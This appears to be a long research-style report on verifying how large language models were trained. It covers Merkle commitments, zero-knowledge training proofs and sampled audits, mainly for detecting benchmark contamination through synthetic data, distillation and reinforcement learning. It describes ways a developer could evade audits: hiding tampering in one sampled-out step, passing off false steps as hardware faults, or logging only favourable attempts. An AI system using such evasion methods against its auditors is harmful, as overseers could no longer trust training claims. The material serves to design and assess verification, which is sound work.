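Proving one multiplication and addition as the chip performed it, including the rounding, takes about 90 constraints. One entry in a typical matrix product of Llama 3.1 405B is a sum of 16,384 products, so proving it takes about 1.5 million constraints.

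A product has tens of millions of entries, and the auditor checks 4,605 of them at random. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that all the checks miss them is

(1 − 0.01)⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that one chip can prove a million constraints per second and costs $2 an hour. By their count, checking every entry in a training step would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints and cost $3 billion. With sampling, a step would take about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints and cost about $14,000, and the proof would take seven hours on 1,024 chips.

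These figures are for 2,048 tokens. A real batch contains millions, and each entry of a weight gradient sums contributions from all of them. Proving a whole batch would therefore take much more computation, unless the auditor also sampled the tokens.

The auditor doesn't have to check every layer of a step. The researchers suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of single layers, 100 of six consecutive layers, and 10 of whole steps. Together these would cost about $326,000, a third of a percent of a $100 million budget. The table gives their estimates for the whole design.

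| Item | Estimated cost for a 405-billion-parameter run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured with a 7-billion-parameter model on 8 chips |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for software not yet optimized |
| Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Calculated: 81 terabytes |
| Proofs | 0.3% | Projected from an assumed proving speed |
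| Total | 2–10% | |

A 10% slowdown would add about a week to a 67-day run. The auditor would also have to pay for the taps, a cost not included in the table.

The 81 terabytes cover only the latest weights. If the auditor could wait until training ended and then choose any step, Fernhill would have to keep everything or replay the run exactly from saved checkpoints. Alternatively, the auditor could check each period of training before Fernhill deletes the data from that period. If Fernhill couldn't produce something the auditor asked for, it would fail the audit rather than be given another step.

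### The price of exact repetition

Making training repeatable accounts for most of the estimated overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that it slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the backward pass through the attention layers, which takes 23% to 82% longer when the order of the additions has to stay fixed. The slowdown would presumably be greater for models that train on longer texts.

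This is much less than OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown, but OPEN-1B lets auditors use different kinds of hardware. Here the rerun has to use the same type of chip as the original, and someone has to write that chip's order of addition and rounding as constraints.

A test on eight chips also can't reveal every problem that would arise on 16,384. Developers often divide each layer of a very large model among the chips in a server, which then add up their partial results. The fastest method for large amounts of data doesn't always add in the same order. The repeatable methods that the researchers tested reduced the speed of the connection between chips by 64% to 89%, and they estimate that even the better one could add 6% to 10% to the time per step. They hope to avoid this with a purpose-built program, which they haven't written yet. The 2% to 10% total remains a projection for a simpler setup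 until someone runs a test at full size.

Hardware faults are another obstacle. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, and a run of this size might have between a hundred and a thousand such errors, which a rerun wouldn't reproduce. An auditor can't tell a single fault from deliberate tampering, so it would have to accept some mismatches. Fernhill could then try to pass off a false step as a fault.

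### What the samples would miss

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed the system mainly to enforce limits on the amount of computation, where cheating tends to be large. If a developer secretly trains on α times as much data as it declared, then Q random checks of the training inputs catch it with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

An auditor needs seven checks for a 99% chance of detecting that a model was trained on twice the declared data, and 49 checks if it was trained on 10% more than declared. But the mathematicians' thousand problems would add only 280,000 tokens to 15.6 trillion, so the auditor would need about 260 million checks for the same chance of detecting them.

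As with other spot checks, Fernhill could put all the problems into one step, and the researchers acknowledge that their samples would probably miss it. An auditor who sampled 1,000 steps out of a million would have about a 0.1% chance of catching it.

The design could later cover every step with a recursive proof, but that would bring back much of the cost that sampling avoids.

### What nobody has built yet

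Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, provided several research fields progress together. The riskiest of the 13 open problems they list is proving the backward pass of a complete language model in the chip's own floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, about 1/400,000 the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and they say a fundamental obstacle at that scale would force them to redesign the protocol.

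The taps also need work. A device that anyone can inspect would have to hash more than 400 gigabits per second. The software that moves data between chips has no fixed public format, so the auditor can't yet tell which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model. The taps can't monitor connections inside a server.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar arrangement of taps and random samples, but keeps zero-knowledge proofs only as a backup in case they mature. Instead, isolated computers would rerun the sampled calculations and report only the result. The developer would have to let its data into those computers, but the auditor wouldn't have to wait for proofs of the backward pass.

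Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design also covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through a small part of the network. Kimi K2, for example, uses only 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token. A proof for such a model would have to show that each token went through the right parts. The researchers leave this to later work, along with reinforcement learning and training across several data centres.

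## Synthetic data, teacher models and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is only the first stage of training a modern model, and much of the data for later stages doesn't exist when pretraining begins. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot built that model on the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot says it added substantially more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) across hundreds of task domains.

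Suppose Fernhill can prove that it pretrained its model on its January corpus and nothing else. In April and May, after the mathematicians have published their test, it trains the model further on text from other models, and then on the model's own attempts at thousands of tasks. The January root is still correct, but it doesn't cover this later training. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, warn that even benchmarks with restricted access leak through other models and continued pretraining. A timestamp on the finished weights would show that the model hadn't been trained on any test written later. For older tests, Fernhill has to account for the data used in each stage of training.

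### Text written by other models

Fernhill buys ten million exercises from a supplier, who used another model to write them. That model, the generator, had trained on the mathematicians' test, and it turned problem 412 into an exercise with different wording and numbers. Fernhill commits to the file before using it. The root is correct, and Fernhill can prove that the file doesn't contain problem 412, because the search checks only for the original wording.

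Developers often check synthetic text in much the same way. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), researchers used language models to rewrite web pages and flagged any document that shared a run of ten words with a test item. In the worst case, they flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents, or 0.057%. No generator family's rate was more than 1.35 times another's. *CHIMERA* (2026), which presents a set of synthetic reasoning problems, reports that they share no runs of 8 or 13 words with GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. Neither check shows whether the generator had learned from the tests.

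Some public models have clearly trained on benchmark test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which had been through pretraining only. It gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let the model keep writing after its answer. It counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of items leaked, followed by the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks.

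| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA main set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| Average score | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

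The last row is harsh on ERNIE, which might have solved some of the leaked items anyway.

It is hard to say how far text from a generator like ERNIE would raise Fernhill's score. Spiesberger and colleagues measured gains of 13 to 17 points from reworded copies. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French models, reports deliberately continuing training on test items, some with the answer options shuffled. The gains were smaller than expected and tapered off.

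### Teachers and students

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher writes, or from the scores the teacher gives to each possible next token. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) explains that learning from text also works when the teacher is a proprietary model, which developers can reach only through an API, an online service that returns the model's answers.

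When a student learns from scores, the text it reads can be free of benchmark items while the scores carry knowledge of the benchmark. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained teachers on GPQA Diamond itself. They then trained students on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, with the loss

(1 − α) × error on the correct answers + α × distance from the teacher's scores

A two-layer version of BERT, an older and very small language model, scored 73.9% on GPQA Diamond with the contaminated teacher and 25.8% without it, which is about what guessing among four options would give. With that teacher, it still scored 69.2% when the researchers replaced MedMCQA with reading-comprehension questions, and 48.5% in a test with α at only 0.1. Students based on the newer Llama 3.2 models scored 30% to 39%.

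Fernhill could publish a root for MedMCQA and truthfully prove that it contains no GPQA question. But the teacher's scores are training data too, so a proof of training would have to include them. Storing the top 32 scores for each token, at six bytes per score, would take about 48 times as much space as the text, and nobody could search the scores for problem 412.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

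A teacher may also pass something on through text unrelated to the benchmark. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained small teachers on GPQA's main set, which includes the 198 Diamond questions. The teachers then continued sequences of numbers or answered general questions from the Dolly collection. The researchers trained students on 3,000 of these examples and tested the students on the Diamond questions.

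The table gives the results in percent for the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 26.3% beforehand. The clean teacher had not trained on the benchmark.

| What the student learned from | Clean teacher | Contaminated teacher | Extra questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, text only | 28.3 | 29.8 | 3 |
| Number sequences, teacher's scores | 28.3 | 29.3 | 2 |
| Dolly, text only | 26.3 | 31.3 | 10 |
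| Dolly, teacher's scores | 25.8 | 29.8 | 8 |

A difference of three questions could easily be luck, especially as the researchers ran most settings only once. They found a larger effect on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, where the same student scored 56.3% after learning from the number sequences of a teacher trained on ARC, and 47.4% after learning from a clean teacher's. But the ARC-trained teacher had seen only ARC's separate training questions, so the gap doesn't show that test answers can pass from teacher to student through number sequences.

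*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a skill can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, after filtering out anything about counting letters or spelling. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. When the researchers trained only the attention layers in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

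A memorized answer key is more arbitrary than a skill like counting. In the experiment closest to memorizing an answer key, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's text learned only the format of the answers. A student trained on the teacher's scores accounted for 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula.

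Transfer also seems to require that teacher and student start from the same base model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen teacher's answers, its counting accuracy was practically unchanged, at 9.5%. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found the effect fragile even between copies of one model. They used number sequences to pass on preferences for animals. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt (its standing instructions) used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, reports transfer in a small Pythia model with all the weights trained.

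The thousand problems are therefore unlikely to reach Fernhill through unrelated text from another company's model. They could more plausibly come from text generated by a contaminated sibling of Fernhill's own model, and an exclusion proof can't rule that out because there is nothing to search for.

### Attempts, graders and reward models

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained this way on computers around the world. A program checked its mathematical answers, and unit tests checked its code. Each attempt depends on the model's weights when it is generated, so Fernhill can't commit to the attempts in advance.

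Problem 412 could simply be one of the tasks. Or a supplier could reword the question and put the benchmark's answer in the grader. The model never reads the answer, but it learns which of its guesses pass. Suppose it guesses correctly 1% of the time and makes 64 attempts. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%

and training then reinforces whatever led to that answer. For tasks that no program can grade, developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores the attempts. Like a teacher, it may have trained on the test. And if the model can search the web during an attempt, it may find the test there.

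*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports possible signs of such leakage in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets practical tasks for coding agents and grades the results with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Choir ranges are fairly standard, so this could have been a guess. But across 66 tasks, the model listed hidden rules for 34, while Kimi K3 did so for six. When solving 63 tasks without such a prompt, it stated hidden rules on nine, while Kimi K3 did so on one.

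The two models share a base, so the difference probably arose in later training. But an automatic judge did the counting, and the results can't show whether the model trained on the tests themselves or on something derived from them. The researchers also cite an earlier audit in which the model kept applying a hidden rule after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it, which is harder to explain as a guess.

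Tests of the finished model are less useful for reinforcement learning data. Most of them assume that training raised the probability the model assigns to its training data, but reinforcement learning rewards outcomes instead, as *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) got better results in *LaRA* by examining the model's internal layers.

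### Choosing by benchmark score

Fernhill can also fit its model to a test without training on any of the test problems. Suppose it tries 20 filters on its corpus, trains a small model on each filtered version, and keeps the filter whose model solves the most of the thousand test problems. Every document under the final root is genuine, and none contains a test problem.

A choice among 20 options can carry at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about the test. A hundred such choices, over filters, settings and checkpoints, could carry up to 432 bits. A three-digit answer contains about 10 bits, so this is about as much information as 43 of those answers. In practice the choices would rarely pick out individual answers, but they could favour the kinds of problem that the test contains.

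*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this kind of tuning "benchmaxxing", a term that also covers training on similar examples. MaxxBench tests for it by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Some of the changed tasks may be harder, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

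A proof of training covers only the run that produced the released weights, not the 19 filters that Fernhill rejected. Fernhill could register every trial run and benchmark score, but it couldn't prove that there were no others. The mathematicians would do better to hold back a second set of problems and compare the scores on the two sets.

### Committing to data in instalments

Most existing protocols don't cover reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues exclude it, along with other online learning and models that train together, such as a reward model that developers update during the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave it as an open problem, though they expect to add it without redesigning their system. The zero-knowledge systems described earlier prove training steps on data the developer has already committed to.

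Choi and colleagues allow for data that arrives in instalments. If Fernhill receives new exercises every week, it hashes each delivery, derives a new seed from the hashes, and trains in the order the seed gives before it sees the next delivery. The hashing takes almost no compute, and the memorization tests still take about 1.3% as much as the training.

Each delivery must be large enough to prevent forgery by trial and error. Eight examples have only 40,320 possible orders, so Fernhill would need about that many tries to find a false list whose seed gave the order it had really used. With twenty examples, it would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tries. The method also needs at least two checkpoints per pass through a delivery, because the memorization tests can only place an example within a stretch of training. Reinforcement learning may use a batch of attempts for just one step. That step averages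 their gradients, so their order within the batch has practically no effect on the model, and the verifier cannot check it against the seed.

### Logging the attempts

Fernhill could instead log each attempt as it happens. Each entry would contain the task, a hash of the checkpoint, the random seed, the full text including any search results, the grade, and a hash of the previous entry. Ten million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would fill 400 gigabytes, which one processor core could hash in about seven minutes.

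The verifier also needs evidence that the attempts came from the stated checkpoint. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a check for projects in which outsiders supply the attempts. For each token, the check selects 32 of the model's internal values, rounds them, and condenses them into a four-byte sketch. Validators compare the sketches with ones computed from the correct checkpoint, allowing for small differences between chips. A hidden hint in the prompt would change the internal values, so the check should also detect that, unless the tolerance is too wide. Storing these sketches would double the size of Fernhill's log.

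To let anyone run this check later, Fernhill would have to keep its checkpoints. *INTELLECT-2*'s relay servers keep only the last five. A thousand checkpoints of a 405-billion-parameter model would take up 810 terabytes, and the drives to store them would cost about $36,000 at the price Baker and colleagues quote.

Fernhill could still make a hundred attempts and log only the ten that suit it. To rule this out, it could commit to the random seeds in advance and make generation exactly repeatable. The starting weights, tasks, graders and seeds would then determine every attempt, so a verifier could regenerate any one of them. But the arithmetic would have to be exactly repeatable in both generation and training, and achieving this across different kinds of hardware made OPEN-1B's training about five times slower.

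### Committing to tasks and graders

Before reinforcement learning starts, Fernhill can publish roots for its tasks, its graders' code and answer keys, and the weights of any reward model. Hashing all this takes minutes, and Fernhill can produce exclusion proofs for the tasks and keys as it would for any other text. If the roots date from before 2 March, when the mathematicians started writing, nothing they commit to can derive from the test. Fernhill would also have to block or log web searches, and timestamp a new root whenever it changed a task or grader.

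For older tests, exclusion proofs again miss reworded tasks. They are even less useful for answer keys. Problem 412 asks for the sum of the positive divisors of 360, which is 1,170, but finding "1170" in a key wouldn't show where the number came from.

### Chaining certificates between models

Teachers, generators and reward models need evidence about their own training. Fernhill could ask each one's developer for a certificate that ties the model's weights to a committed corpus, with proofs about what the corpus contains. It would then include those certificates in its own:

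certificate = H(weights ‖ corpus root ‖ teacher's certificate ‖ reward model's certificate)

The teacher's certificate would include the certificate of its own teacher, and so on back to models that learned from no other model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see proofs of pretraining as the starting point for such chains, since every fine-tuned model depends on a pretraining run. Under their design, preparing for these proofs would add an estimated 2% to 10% to each developer's training costs, and producing them would cost extra. If each certificate independently had a 1% chance of being false, a chain of ten would have nearly a 10% chance of containing a false one.

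Fernhill would also have to prove that the certified teacher wrote the text. Xia and colleagues' correction implies a proving time of 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving ten billion tokens would take about 124 years on one chip, or $2.2 million at $2 an hour. At the speed Attestable reports for its whole-number format, it would cost about $105,000. Either cost is far less than that of proving the teacher's training step by step.

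A chain stops at any model without a certificate. When Fernhill can reach a model only through an API, it receives text but no proof. Fernhill can timestamp the text on arrival to show that it could not have been copied from a test written later. If the test already existed, Fernhill can either leave the text out or trust the provider. *Gaperon* describes anyone comparing open models with closed ones as relying on the same kind of trust.

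## Why developers have not adopted these methods

Nobody has proved how a leading model was trained. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that no technical means of checking claims about such training existed. A leading developer may have timestamped a root of its corpus without outsiders knowing, since a timestamp token doesn't identify the client and a log entry may use a key that outsiders don't recognize. But a root can't support Fernhill's claim unless someone can connect it with Fernhill.

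### What developers have published

The best-documented commitments come from open projects, such as the step hashes for OPEN-1B and the file hashes for Pythia's training data. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, but the signatures cover the finished weights, not the training data.

Developers address contamination by reporting training cutoffs, describing their own filters, or no longer reporting scores on a compromised benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Outsiders could search Olmo 3's public training data and find the test items its filters had missed, but they can't search a closed corpus.

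Liu and Sharma released a public leaderboard along with Training Witnesses. A developer adds a few lines to its training code to stream the records to the website during training. The website checks them, signs the result and stores the data hashes in a Bloom filter for quick searches. A developer can also submit a record of its test results, but the website doesn't check the scoring. Runs without a certificate can also appear on the leaderboard, but readers have to trust the developer about them.

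Liu and Sharma built their system mainly for researchers and consider it ready for academic and open-weight models. They complain that machine learning papers often compare methods unfairly and arrive too fast for anyone to check (one conference, ICLR, received 60,000 submissions this year). The verifier needs a model's starting and final weights, so the system can't certify a model offered only through an API. It is unclear how many outside developers have used the system.

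### What governments and customers ask for

Six US companies have promised outside audits, but apparently not of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" here means AI in general; Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, keep the models from hacking into other systems, and undergo outside assessments and reviews by an independent board committee. None of these commitments concerns training data or benchmark scores. Duball reports no means of enforcement, though President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

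*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later set dates. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells such assessments, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who counts as a qualified or independent auditor. She warns that an assessor may agree to a narrow scope, and that customers may mistake the result for a broader endorsement. Fernhill could pass an audit of its safety controls and report its score of 910 without the auditor looking at the corpus. It could ask the auditor to check the corpus for benchmark items, but the accord's reported terms don't require that.

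The law requires somewhat more. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a guide from the think tank Third Way, explains that the European Union requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and their copyright policies. California and New York require risk assessments and incident reports. The mathematicians might learn from a summary that Fernhill used web pages and textbooks, but not whether problem 412 was on one of those pages. Regulators also take other facts about training on trust. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the EU applies stricter rules to models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations and relies on developers to report the figure.

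There is little evidence that customers want proof about training data. In 2024, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* suggested that developers might lose customers by being secretive, such as those who want a model trained without copyrighted material. Desai's advice to executives choosing a supplier is mostly about who audited the safeguards, what the audits examined and what they left out. She describes a new service that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Benchmark makers have found ways to protect themselves without developers' help. For example, MathArena uses new competitions and M-GATE uses secret test items.

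### Reasons not to publish a dated root

Closed developers most likely avoid publishing roots because of legal risk, although this is an inference from their incentives. Cost is not the obstacle, since hashing the corpus costs about a dollar and dating the root can be free. Suppose a newspaper sues Fernhill for training on its articles. Without a published root, the newspaper has to work with whatever files Fernhill produces. If Fernhill had already published a root and said it covered the training corpus, the newspaper could ask a court to order Fernhill to produce the files behind it. If Fernhill removed an article first, the remaining files would no longer match the root. Salting the hashes would stop the newspaper from searching them on its own, but a court could order Fernhill to hand over the salts.

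*Trustless Audits* opens with a similar case, in which a rights holder wants to know whether a developer used their work. A commitment would help the rights holder find out, which is why Fernhill's lawyers might advise against it. If the root raised Fernhill's chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit by one percentage point, it would cost Fernhill $5 million on average. A developer that had licensed all its data would benefit from a commitment, because it could answer the newspaper with an exclusion proof.

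Developers worry about lawsuits. Duball notes that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". That warning concerns what its models might do, so it supports the copyright explanation only indirectly.

Publishing a root also makes a developer's honest mistakes easier to prove. EleutherAI appears to have trained one Pythia model on a different version of the Pile from the one it documented. A research group can correct such an error on a web page, but a company that had publicly committed to the wrong files might have to explain the mistake to customers and investors.

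Trade secrets are a better-documented concern. *Trustless Audits* reports that companies increasingly treat data and weights as trade secrets, and gives the example of Twitter, which released its recommendation algorithm without the model's weights. But this is a weak reason to withhold a root, which is 32 bytes long and doesn't reveal the number of documents. A Merkle proof does reveal the approximate number. If it contains 34 hashes, the corpus probably has between 8.6 billion and 17.2 billion documents. Fernhill could hide this by adding six levels of random hashes at the top of the tree, which would lengthen each proof by 192 bytes. A manifest that lists sources and quotas would reveal far more, but Fernhill can publish a root without one.

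Changing the data during training makes a commitment harder to keep up to date. If Fernhill finds a bug in a filter halfway through and replaces some of the data, the January root no longer describes what the model trained on. Fernhill can date a new root for each change, but someone has to remember to do it every time, and a missed one might look like an attempt to hide something.

Developers also lack an agreed standard for what to commit to. Existing schemes differ on whether to hash examples or batches, and on whether to include the model's architecture and starting weights. A developer that adopts one now can't be sure a future verifier will accept it. This may well discourage developers, but there is no direct evidence of how much.

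Open developers have already published their corpora, so publishing a Merkle root would reveal no secrets, and a newspaper can search the text without one. Yet the hashes on public datasets are mostly meant to protect people who download the files, and few of those people check them. Secrecy and copyright can't explain this, which suggests that a lack of demand matters too.

A root on its own would also earn Fernhill little credit, because it doesn't show that the model was trained on the corpus. A dated hash of the finished weights is more useful for any test written afterwards, and it gives the newspaper no new evidence about the data.

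Competition weakens the incentive further. Suppose Fernhill's clean model scores 850 and a rival's contaminated model scores 910. If Fernhill publishes a root, it remains in second place unless readers discount scores that lack one. They have little reason to do that while nearly every score lacks one. Some readers may not mind contamination much, since Xiao and Cheng found that it rarely changes the order of models on a leaderboard.

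### Reasons not to prove the training

Developers have not adopted these proofs for the largest models because nobody has built a system that could produce them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that earlier zero-knowledge systems for language models covered only inference or LoRA fine-tuning, for models of up to about 13 billion parameters. They think a developer could justify adding a few percent to the cost but not doubling it. Their own design might stay within that limit, but they expect a proof of concept to take about three years.

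Even if the system existed, Fernhill might hesitate to use it, because the company would have to settle its data and settings before training and let an auditor attach devices to its network. A delay of up to a week in a 67-day run could also matter to a company racing its rivals. These are inferences, and nobody can test them until a developer has a working system to accept or reject.

For small models, Training Witnesses adds less than a fifth to training time and takes little work to install, so these burdens are unlikely to deter developers. They may not have adopted the system yet because it is too new.

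Governments might demand full proofs before benchmark users do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the tools to be ready before countries negotiate limits on AI, because agreements that nobody can check tend to lack credibility. Governments have still signed such agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification system.

### Whether adoption would be worth it

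A developer could reasonably decide that a benchmark score doesn't justify the work of proving its training. Customers mostly want to know how well a model handles new problems, and the direct way to measure that is to test it on new problems. If Fernhill dates its weights and the mathematicians then write another thousand problems, it doesn't matter whether the old test reached the model through reworded exercises or a contaminated teacher model, either of which an exclusion proof could miss. At $1,000 per problem, the new test would cost $1 million, and every developer could take it. Preparing a single run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's for proof would cost an estimated $2 million to $10 million, not including the cost of producing the proofs.

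An auditor with access to the corpus could also search for reworded problems without proving each calculation. In 2024, *Trustless Audits* judged this "rarely practical" because the auditor would need scarce expertise, strong security and access to trade secrets. Six leading companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors, so this objection looks weaker than it did, but an auditor can probably assess safety controls with much less access than a search of the whole corpus would need. *Trustless Audits* also considered multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate together without showing each other their data. Training an 8-layer image network this way, with protection against cheating, might require them to exchange 5 petabytes of data and pay $450,000 in network fees.

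Fresh tests also have drawbacks. If Fernhill runs the model on its own servers, it will see the questions, so testing its next model will require another thousand. The new problems may be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores are hard to compare from year to year. And the newspaper can't learn from a mathematics test whether Fernhill used its articles.

A root would help auditors. An auditor who receives a folder of files from Fernhill can't tell whether Fernhill left something out last week. A root from January would rule out later deletions, and it would let a second auditor confirm a year later that both had examined the same corpus. Desai argues that assessors need enough evidence to defend a finding when the developer disputes it, and a dated corpus would be part of that evidence.

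All this favours the root much more than the full proof. Fernhill can put off exclusion proofs until somebody asks for them, but it can't go back and date a corpus it never committed to. Storing one copy of 62 terabytes of text would cost about $2,800 at the drive price Baker and colleagues quote. The main drawback is the legal risk, which depends on what the corpus contains.

Benchmark makers could change developers' incentives by listing only scores that come with a dated root and a hash of the weights. Fernhill's rivals would then have to publish both too, so Fernhill would no longer be taking the legal risk alone. Developers that considered the risk too high might stop submitting scores, and the benchmark would lose some of the models its readers most want to compare.
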